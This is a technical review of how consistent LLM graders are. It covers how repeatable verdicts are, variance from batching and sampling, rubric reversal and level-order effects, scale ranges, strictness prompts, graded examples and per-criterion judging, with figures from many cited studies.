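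## Whether a grader repeats its verdicts and treats similar answers alike

When a grader's verdict changes after someone edits an answer, the edit may have caused the change, or the grader may have given a different verdict even without it. To tell which, we need to know how consistent the grader is, which involves four separate questions.

| Question | What stays the same | Example of a failure |
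|---|---|---|
| Does the grader repeat itself? | Grader, rubric and answer | The 8-gram answer gets a 1 for safety on one run and a 3 on the next |
| Does it treat near-identical answers alike? | Grader, rubric and relevant content | A polished and a clumsy answer with the same dose get different correctness scores |
| Does its severity stay the same across a batch? | Grader and rubric | It grades the last hundred answers a point more strictly than the first hundred |
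| Does it agree with other graders? | Rubric and answer | One model passes the answer and another fails it |

A grader can repeat its verdicts and still not treat similar answers alike. For example, a grader that always marks down clumsy prose under correctness will give the same answer the same score each time, but it will score a clumsy answer lower on correctness than an equally correct one that is well written.

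### Why the same request can produce different verdicts

When a grader scores the same answer differently from one run to the next, the most common cause is that the software deliberately chooses each token with some randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is. At temperature 1, a score with a probability of 30% comes up in about 30% of runs. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at temperature zero the software always picks it.

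A grader run at temperature zero should therefore give the same verdict every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding makes the results vary only if the order of the additions changes. A commercial service processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change that order. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the problem to the varying load on these services. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins.

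Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect on a small model with half a billion parameters. Running the same text alone twice never changed the most likely next token, but running it in a batch of 32 changed that token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 were near-ties, meaning that if the top two tokens had been the only options, their probabilities would have been no further apart than about 51% and 49%. Storing numbers with more digits removed these changes but roughly doubled the memory and computation needed.

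A grader that gives its score immediately should be affected only when two scores are nearly tied. A grader that reasons first is more vulnerable, because one changed word can alter the rest of its reasoning. At a rate of 0.19% per token, 300 tokens of reasoning would contain at least one change about 43% of the time, if the changes were independent. Many of these changes would probably not affect the verdict.

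Tests of repeatability can also overstate how consistent a grader is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) sent the same grading requests several times, but the service at first returned a stored copy of its earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly repeatable.

### How often verdicts change

Stureborg and colleagues provided an early baseline, finding a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587 between repeated GPT-4 samples on SummEval. Human experts reached 0.659, so GPT-4's repeated scores agreed less than scores from different people did. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the paper's standard prompt used a 10-point scale and the experts used a 5-point one.

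In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The *flip rate* is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. If the verdict is A in 43 of 50 runs and B in the other seven, the flip rate is 14%. Two randomly chosen runs would have different verdicts about 24% of the time (1 − 0.86² − 0.14²).

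Flip rates at temperature 1 averaged 13.6% but varied greatly between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about 30% of tasks had no flips. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between runs, so a judge that always favoured the first answer could produce flips without any randomness of its own. At temperature zero, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the service's calculations, but answer order could explain some of them if it still varied in those runs.

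In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with identical settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, and another was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. The table shows alpha between the three runs.

| Grader | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
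| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. For comparison, alpha between different people on the conversations was 0.48. Repeatability also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were highly repeatable on coherence and factual consistency but not on fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, a few small differences between runs could produce a low alpha.

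Other graders have been much steadier. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about codebases five times. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 criterion verdicts. Cohen's kappa between runs was 0.983, so the agreement did not come merely from giving nearly every criterion the same verdict. The benchmark's narrow, self-contained criteria may help, but the judge is also stronger than those in the other experiments. It is hard to say which matters more without testing the same model on both kinds of task.

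Small variations can still affect a close ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its GPT-4o mini judgments ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But the scores of neighbouring models in the ranking typically differed by about the width of those intervals.

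### Splitting the variation into its sources

Scores can vary because the answers differ or because the grader is inconsistent. Yagubyan also had the two judges score each answer 50 times on a 10-point scale. Differences between tasks accounted for 55% of the variance in these scores, and differences between runs for 45%. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, so a single score had a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.2 points.

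The 55/45 split partly reflects the choice of answers, which had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The variance was about 0.44 between answers and 0.36 between runs. If the same judge had graded answers with a variance of 4, differences between answers would have accounted for 92% of the total variance (4 / 4.36), but the judge would have been no more repeatable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about KR-20, a reliability coefficient that is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. On one set of answers KR-20 was 0.52, and a judge that made no errors would have produced the same value.

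With several graders, the variance can be split further. Suppose two judges give two chatbots these average scores over many questions:

| | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Judge 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot's average | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

P's average score is 0.25 above the overall average of 3.5, and judge 1's is 0.5 above it. Adding both effects to 3.5 predicts that judge 1 will give P a 4.25. The actual score is 4.5, and the extra 0.25 is an *interaction*, because judge 1 raises P's score by more than it raises scores in general. Squaring the three effects gives 0.0625 for the chatbots, 0.25 for the judges and 0.0625 for the interaction, so the judges' difference in severity accounts for two-thirds of the variation.

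That difference does not affect a comparison of P with Q if the same judges score both, but the interaction does, because judge 1 scores P a full point higher than Q and judge 2 scores them equally. Adding more questions would make the estimate of each judge's scores more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

Anand applied this reasoning to about 350,000 judgments by nine judges, covering dozens of AI systems and four sets of questions, with three runs of each. The error variance for comparing systems is

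σ²(system × question)/q + σ²(system × judge)/j + σ²(system × question × judge)/(qj) + σ²(run)/(qjr)

where q is the number of questions, j the number of judges and r the number of runs. Reliability is the true variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

Suppose the true variance is 0.08, the system × question variance is 0.30, the system × judge variance is 0.02, and the last two terms in the formula have a combined variance of 0.30 before division. One judge and one run on 30 questions give an error variance of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04 and a reliability of 0.67. With 300 questions, reliability rises to 0.78, and more questions cannot raise it above 0.80 with a single judge. Adding a second judge on the original 30 questions raises reliability from 0.67 to 0.76 with 60 judgments instead of 300.

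In Anand's data, the limit for a single judge on MT-Bench questions was 0.60 when the panel included weak and outdated judges and 0.80 when it consisted of six current ones. With the current judges, the limits on the other three question sets were 0.83 to 0.93. The limit was 0.99 when four judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, but that estimate comes from only 11 systems.

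The study also compared LLM judges with people on SummEval. For one quality of the summaries, it divided the variance from raters' disagreements over the 16 summarisation systems by the true variance between those systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Anand describes the LLM judges as more self-consistent than the experts, but this ratio measures agreement between different raters about the systems, which doesn't show whether one rater would repeat its own scores. The result is compatible with the poor repeatability that Stureborg and colleagues found on the same dataset, because a judge's erratic scores for single summaries can average out over 100 articles and leave its ranking of the systems steady. Anand also cautions that the comparison uses an old task that probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are.

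### Testing answers that differ in one respect

A fair grader responds to changes in the relevant content and ignores other changes, so a test of fairness needs both kinds of edit. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used both in its test of scientific overclaiming. One model wrote the edits, a second model checked them, and three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect.

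The human check showed that some of the supposedly harmless edits were flawed because the model had lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, a majority of annotators saw a change in how much was claimed. The researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit because the annotators could not agree on them, so the experiment does not show how the judges respond to length.

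A judge that changes its verdict readily will catch more real changes but also change its verdict on more harmless edits. To compare the seven judges fairly, the researchers asked them for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The table shows average rates across the judges.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts changed |
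|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | no | 3% |
| Different level of formality | no | 5% |
| Clauses in a different order | no | 8% |
| Hedge removed ("may improve" to "improves") | yes | 21% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | yes | 24% |
| Wider population | yes | 30% |
| One observation restated as a general property | yes | 36% |
| Stated conditions removed | yes | 38% |
| Stronger quantifier | yes | 45% |
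| Extension to another field | yes | 45% |

The judges missed more than half of every type of meaningful edit. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 98% of harmless edits, tied for the best result, but detected only 9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the meaningful edits, but a test of stability alone would have ranked it below Llama because it kept its verdict on 92% of the harmless ones.

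Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because a judge can lower its score when a claim is made slightly stronger, but by too little to change the verdict. Most of the seven judges were also small or low-priced models.

Swapping the order of two answers is a simpler matched test because both texts stay the same. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The effect varied by system, up to 25 points, so comparing every pair in both orders is safer than subtracting a fixed correction.

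### Severity that varies with the work

An LLM grader that judges each answer in a separate request has no memory of the previous ones, so it can't get tired or gradually lower its standard as a teacher might. But it may be stricter with some kinds of work than with others. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding sessions and too lenient with research reports.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with human raters on seven datasets with graded criteria. On six of them, every judge gave lower scores on average than the human raters. In an earlier test by the same researchers on synthetic chatbot conversations, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash awarded the top level too often.

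The gap was largest on essays by English learners. Of the human labels, 36.3% were level 4 or 5, while no LLM judge gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels. Part of this gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which raised the labels by about 0.23 levels on average. They suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' rubric, but did not test this.

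If a grader is equally strict with all the essays, their ranking stays the same, though fewer will reach a fixed pass mark. In a batch that mixes essays with other work, the essays would also rank lower than they should.

Severity can also change over time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that requests under the same model name may later return different verdicts, since most of the names they used did not specify a fixed version. Periodically regrading a fixed set of answers would reveal such a change, provided the service did not return stored replies.

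### Graders that agree on the wrong verdict

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score above the human average | 23 points | 10 points |

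Llama was the more repeatable grader, but it agreed less with people and was more lenient, so repeatability would have been a poor way to choose between these two models. The people agreed closely with one another (their average correlation was 0.97), so disputes among them don't explain Llama's lower agreement with them. Both models are old, and newer graders may do better.

Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, because different models are less likely to make the same random error, though they can still share a misreading. The next table shows average quadratic-weighted kappas from Rao and Callison-Burch for four judges. Three are LLMs, and the fourth, Jev, is a "decision model" that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

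| Work | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies from AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies based on a given fact | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
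| Chat replies based on a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven datasets. But on four of the six datasets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than one human rater agreed with the rest. Low agreement with the labels is therefore partly due to noise in the labels. The problem with the judges is clearest on the essays, where human raters agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with them.

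Rao and Callison-Burch also examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on each dataset, 84 in all. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). About 50% would be expected from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and label. Switching to the vendors' higher-priced models only reduced the share to 95%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the rubric. On the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed the same pattern less strongly. The LLM judges repeated 87% of Decider's most confident errors, and unlike the judges, Decider gave lower scores than people did on only four of the seven datasets. The judges' shared standard is therefore common but not universal.

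### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging several runs removes random variation but leaves any error that the runs have in common. For k independent runs,

expected squared error = (grader's long-run average − correct score)² + variance between runs / k

Suppose the correct safety score for the 8-gram answer is 1, and a grader's scores average 3 with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5 for one run and 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 for the average of ten. More runs would reduce the variance further, but the expected squared error would stay above 4 because the scores would still center on 3.

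Majority voting can even make a grader less accurate. If the grader wrongly passes the answer in 60% of runs, a majority of 11 runs will be wrong 75% of the time. Voting helps when the grader is usually right. If it correctly fails the answer in 80% of runs, a majority of 11 will be right 99% of the time.

In Yagubyan's experiment, a judge's verdict on a single run matched its majority verdict over 50 runs 87% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs on average, and on the least stable tasks 50 runs were not enough. These figures don't measure whether the majority verdict was correct.

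Haldar and Hockenmaier checked their three graders against human labels. The table shows each grader's balanced accuracy on the summaries. Each single-run figure is the mean of three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Grader | One run | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
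| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but did not bring Llama close to Qwen3. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling harms accuracy, though each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. It is safer to conclude only that the graders were no more accurate when they always gave the same verdict.

Using several different models can remove errors peculiar to each one, which repeating a single model cannot do. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found more than twice as much disagreement between model families as within them, so a panel from one family provides fewer independent verdicts than its size suggests. Running the same model through another provider added almost no independence.

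Combining varied judges does not remove the errors they share. On SummEval, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last few increases in size did not improve tau. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case in which their judges' median verdict was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

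## How the wording and numbering of a rubric shift the standard

Adding more runs or judges can't remove an error that comes from the rubric itself. The same rubric can be written in many ways. For example, the safety levels for the paracetamol answer could run from 1 to 5 or from E to A, start with the best level or the worst, and describe each level in a phrase or a paragraph. If two versions mean the same thing, a grader should give the same grades under both.

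A change in a criterion's meaning should change the grades, but the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested kept most of its verdicts when they reversed a criterion. They also trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this isn't a fault in itself. To isolate the effect of a rubric's form, researchers have to keep its meaning and the answers fixed and change only its presentation.

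### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this by reversing the numbers:

1. A judge scores a set of answers with the original rubric, in which 5 is the best level.
2. It scores the same answers with a reversed rubric, in which 1 is the best level. The criteria stay the same.
3. Software converts the reversed scores by subtracting each from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 4 becomes a 2. On a ten-point scale it subtracts from 11.
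4. The judge scores the answers again with the original rubric, to show how often its scores change anyway.

The result is a *deficit*:

deficit = agreement between the two original runs − agreement between the first original run and the converted reversed run

Suppose the original rubric describes a safety score of 1 as "could cause serious harm", and the reversed rubric gives that description a 5. A judge that scores the 8-gram answer 1 and then 5 has kept its standard, because the second score converts to 6 − 5 = 1. If the judge gives a 4 the second time, the converted score is 2, and the answer has moved up a level. Suppose also that, over 100 answers, two runs with the original rubric match 90 times, while the original and converted scores match 75 times. The deficit is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

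Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and zero in the other. In 30 it exceeded 0.02, their threshold for a difference of practical size. These are the results for five of the judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Agreement, original rubric twice | Agreement, original and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
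| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Gemma 4 almost always repeats its scores when the rubric stays the same, so most of its disagreement comes from the renumbering. GPT-5.4 changes about 14% of its scores even with the same rubric. Without the repeat run, the two models would look equally robust, at 0.808 for Gemma 4 and 0.819 for GPT-5.4.

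A deficit has several possible causes. A judge may recognise an excellent answer but still write 5, since high numbers usually mean high quality. It may also favour a particular number. If it writes 4 in both runs, the converted score will be 2 and the runs will disagree. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes correcting this bias by asking the model for random numbers, with a description of the grading task in the prompt, and then lowering the probability of the numbers it picks too often.

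The deficit also doesn't show how far scores moved, because a change from 4 to 5 counts the same as one from 1 to 5. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would have no deficit, since a 3 stays a 3 when the scale is reversed (6 − 3 = 3). Mistakes on a reversed scale may never occur in ordinary grading, where the best level nearly always has the highest number. Averages also hide many of the changes. On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the four systems identically on the original and reversed scales, although GPT-4o mini's two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.286.

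Six of the seven judges had their smallest SummEval deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a criterion is more robust when the judge can compare the work with something outside it. Their results only partly support this, because safety was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench despite its fairly explicit criteria.

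### Averaging the two directions

One remedy is to average the original score with the converted one. Compared with a single original run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040 in Kendall's tau. On benchmarks with a known better answer, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations.

However, averaging two runs usually gives better results than a single run, even without reversing the rubric. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the mixed average with the average of two original runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open-weight judges on the five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. For example, it raised Gemma 4's accuracy on RewardBench by 2.84 percentage points over two original runs, but by only 0.19 points over two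 reversed runs. The reversed rubric may simply have suited that judge better.

Averaging removes a directional error only if the two rubrics shift the score by the same amount in opposite directions. If one adds 0.4 points and the other subtracts 0.4, the errors cancel, but any error both rubrics share remains. Using both directions makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice, which is useful when a developer doesn't know which direction works better.

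### The order and labels of the levels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order or labels of a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions the same. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 with sampling switched off. The table shows the share of scores on BiGGen-Bench that differed from the scores given with an ordinary list from 1 to 5.

| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
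|---|---|---|
| Level 5 listed first | 24% | 46% |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals i to v | 17% | 33% |

Li and colleagues did not subtract the score changes that a rerun alone would cause. In the scale-reversal experiment, GPT-4o mini changed about 6% of its scores on the same benchmark when rerun with an identical prompt, so the true effects are probably somewhat smaller than reported.

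For GPT-4o, the scores that changed moved by only about 1.2 levels on average, and the correlation with human scores hardly changed (0.57 with the ordinary list, 0.56 to 0.59 with the others). Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as listing the best level first or using letters. But the format that helped one model often hurt another, and many of the gains are small and reported without margins of error. The newer experiments on rubric format kept ordinary numbers, so it is unclear whether letters and Roman numerals still affect 2026 models.

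The order of the levels does still matter in some newer models. Xu and colleagues scored each text under ten orderings of the levels, in which every score appeared in every position equally often. A judge that followed only the descriptions would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On the summaries, four of the six judges chose as follows:

| Judge | Chose the first level listed | Chose the last level listed |
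|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the preference differs between models, so no single order suits them all. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but averaging over different orders worked better. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. This supports Autorubric's default of shuffling the options.

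When Xu and colleagues ranked competing answers to the same prompt, averaging scores over ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties. With sampling switched off, a fixed order gives nearly the same whole-number score every time, so two answers can easily tie, while an average over ten orders can separate them by a tenth of a point.

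The order of the criteria mattered about as much in practice. When the judges scored several criteria in one reply, moving a criterion from its best position to its worst changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the type of text. The largest shift was 0.8 points, for Qwen3.5 9B on the summaries. Shuffling the levels does not remove this effect if the criteria are always listed in the same order.

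### The range of the numbers

A largely overlapping team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade its own answers with 13 different number ranges and converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the averages stayed between 85.2 and 89.1. On the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard, they varied more:

| Range | Average on Arena-Hard |
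|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 |

Part of the drop from 97.4 to 93.3 could come from the finer scale. If the judge uses whole numbers, an excellent answer with one small flaw must get either 80% or 100% on a scale from 0 to 5, but it can get 90% on a scale from 0 to 10.

Awkward ranges cause a different problem. About 16% of the converted scores from a 3-to-4 range differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 81.5% from the equally wide range of 6.2 to 7.2. Rounding would explain this, since a judge that writes 7 instead of 7.2 for a perfect answer has given it (7 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80%. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the range from 0.74 to 1.48 produced differences of more than 10 points on 28.8% of the Arena-Hard answers in one analysis and 13.8% in another.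 Nobody is likely to choose a range like 6.2 to 7.2, but the result is a reason not to assume that conversion makes any two ranges equivalent.

A scale centred on zero is a more realistic case. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared the results with averages of 15 people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to the 1 to 7 scale. A judge can easily treat zero as "not toxic", but it is the scale's midpoint, so a harmless sentence rated 0 converts to a 4 instead of a 1. Longer prompts that described each level reduced the error.

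### Stricter verdicts with the same accuracy

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested the ten models on pass-or-fail verdicts. For each of 600 difficult questions, the models saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct. Combining the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 setups. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across these setups, and changing the prompt detail altered it by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

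*Leniency*, however, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, a drop of 28.9 points. The direction was the same for nine of the ten models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. It is therefore not a pass rate, and the judges did not fail an extra 29% of the answers. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers, which the two prompts would divide roughly like this:

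| Prompt | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Longest | 11 | 10 | 21 |

With the longer prompt, the judge makes six fewer wrong passes and six more wrong fails. Accuracy stays the same because it counts both kinds of error equally, but the judge now passes 12 fewer answers, or 2% of the total. Its errors are also more evenly balanced, so it has become stricter without becoming too strict. The change could matter a lot for the paracetamol answer, where a wrong pass is much more dangerous than a wrong fail.

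For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers took as correct the verdict that at least 90% of the setups shared, so an error common to nearly all the judges would count as correct in the accuracy figures. The longest prompt added detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these made the judges stricter. Lower reasoning effort had no significant effect on leniency.

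Measures of ranking can hide differences in severity. In Sunkavalli's essay study, two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Changing the prompt altered the order of the models from strictest to most lenient for English essays but not for Portuguese ones, so a correction worked out for one rubric wording may not suit another.

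### Telling a grader to be strict

Developers sometimes adjust severity by adding a sentence about how strict the grader should be. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using a computer vision exam that 570 students took. Two people had marked every paper, and their totals out of 35 differed by 2.61 points on average.

The neutral prompt described the grader as strict but fair. The harsh prompt described it as a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and added: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The table shows the average distance between the model's marks and the mean of the two human marks.

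| Grader | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 |

Under the harsh prompt, the three leading commercial models became less accurate but kept grading. Of 17 open-weight models, 14 had average errors of at least 8 points, and two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, gave almost everyone zero.

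The word "harsh" had little effect on its own. When Habibullah and colleagues used it without the two sentences about withholding credit, the error of each of the three models they tested changed by less than two points. When they replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept those sentences, Mistral still gave almost no marks. The ban on partial credit contradicts the rubric, which awards it, so the lower marks come partly from following instructions. But some graders followed both instructions at once. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the papers given a zero had a written reason that listed partial credit.

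On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh prompt made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate. Nearly all of them had marked too generously under the neutral prompt, and the harsh wording offset that. A developer who tested the prompt only on this exam might conclude that strict wording improves grading in general.

### What level descriptions and examples add

A level description defines what separates a 3 from a 4, so the grader doesn't have to decide for itself. A graded example shows that boundary in actual work. Both should make the standard depend less on the model and on incidental features of the prompt.

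There is good evidence that judges need some guidance of this kind. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance. Without a rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. Most of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, though, so less of it can be attributed to the level descriptions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B needed both level descriptions and reference answers to agree well with people.

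More detail in the prompt helps most where the standard is unclear. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the longest prompts raised agreement with human ratings of toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 (Krippendorff's alpha). For sentiment, on which people already agreed more closely, alpha stayed at about 0.96 whatever the prompt.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clearer wording increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses on which five current judges disagreed most, adding examples where suitable ones existed. On SummEval, this raised alpha among the judges by 0.069. Rewriting other clauses in the same way had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses. On two other datasets, even the judges' agreement with one another did not clearly improve.

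Graded examples can also anchor a judge's scores. Li and colleagues began their study after noticing that a single example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of a financial assistant's unrelated answers. In their experiments, reference answers scored from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards the reference's score. A reference answer with full marks did not have this drawback and gave some of the best agreement with human scores.

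*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that when the software selected graded essays similar to the one being marked, scores drifted towards the most recent examples. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed essay gave the models a steady range. Xu and colleagues found that two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, cut the preference for certain list positions by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt. Huynh and colleagues report that representative examples tend to help on essays. A small set that covers the whole scale and stays the same for every answer therefore seems safer than a single example or a changing selection.

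Researchers can also use human-graded work to correct a model's grading without putting that work in the prompt. Sunkavalli compared a model's scores with human scores and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to achieve most of the error reduction possible with this kind of correction. Habibullah and colleagues instead trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from their two exams. Harsh wording had raised the untrained models' average error by up to 20 points, but after training it changed the error by no more than 0.32.

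## Judging criteria one at a time or all together

A model can also give different grades under the same rubric depending on whether it judges all the criteria in one request (whole-rubric judging) or each criterion in a separate request (per-criterion judging). Researchers often recommend separate requests to protect against halo effects, but the measured benefit ranges from none to a large increase in agreement with human judgments.

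### What separate requests could gain and lose

Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the excess correlation between essay scores in Sunkavalli's experiment, possibly because the grader had no earlier scores to anchor on.

Judging each criterion in a separate request may also make the grader look harder for evidence. A model judging twenty criteria in one reply may examine some closely and pass over the rest. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much three current LLM judges reasoned before answering. When the judges saw the whole rubric at once, total reasoning fell by about half for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by a third for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges may have checked each criterion less, or they may only have avoided working through the same answer several times.

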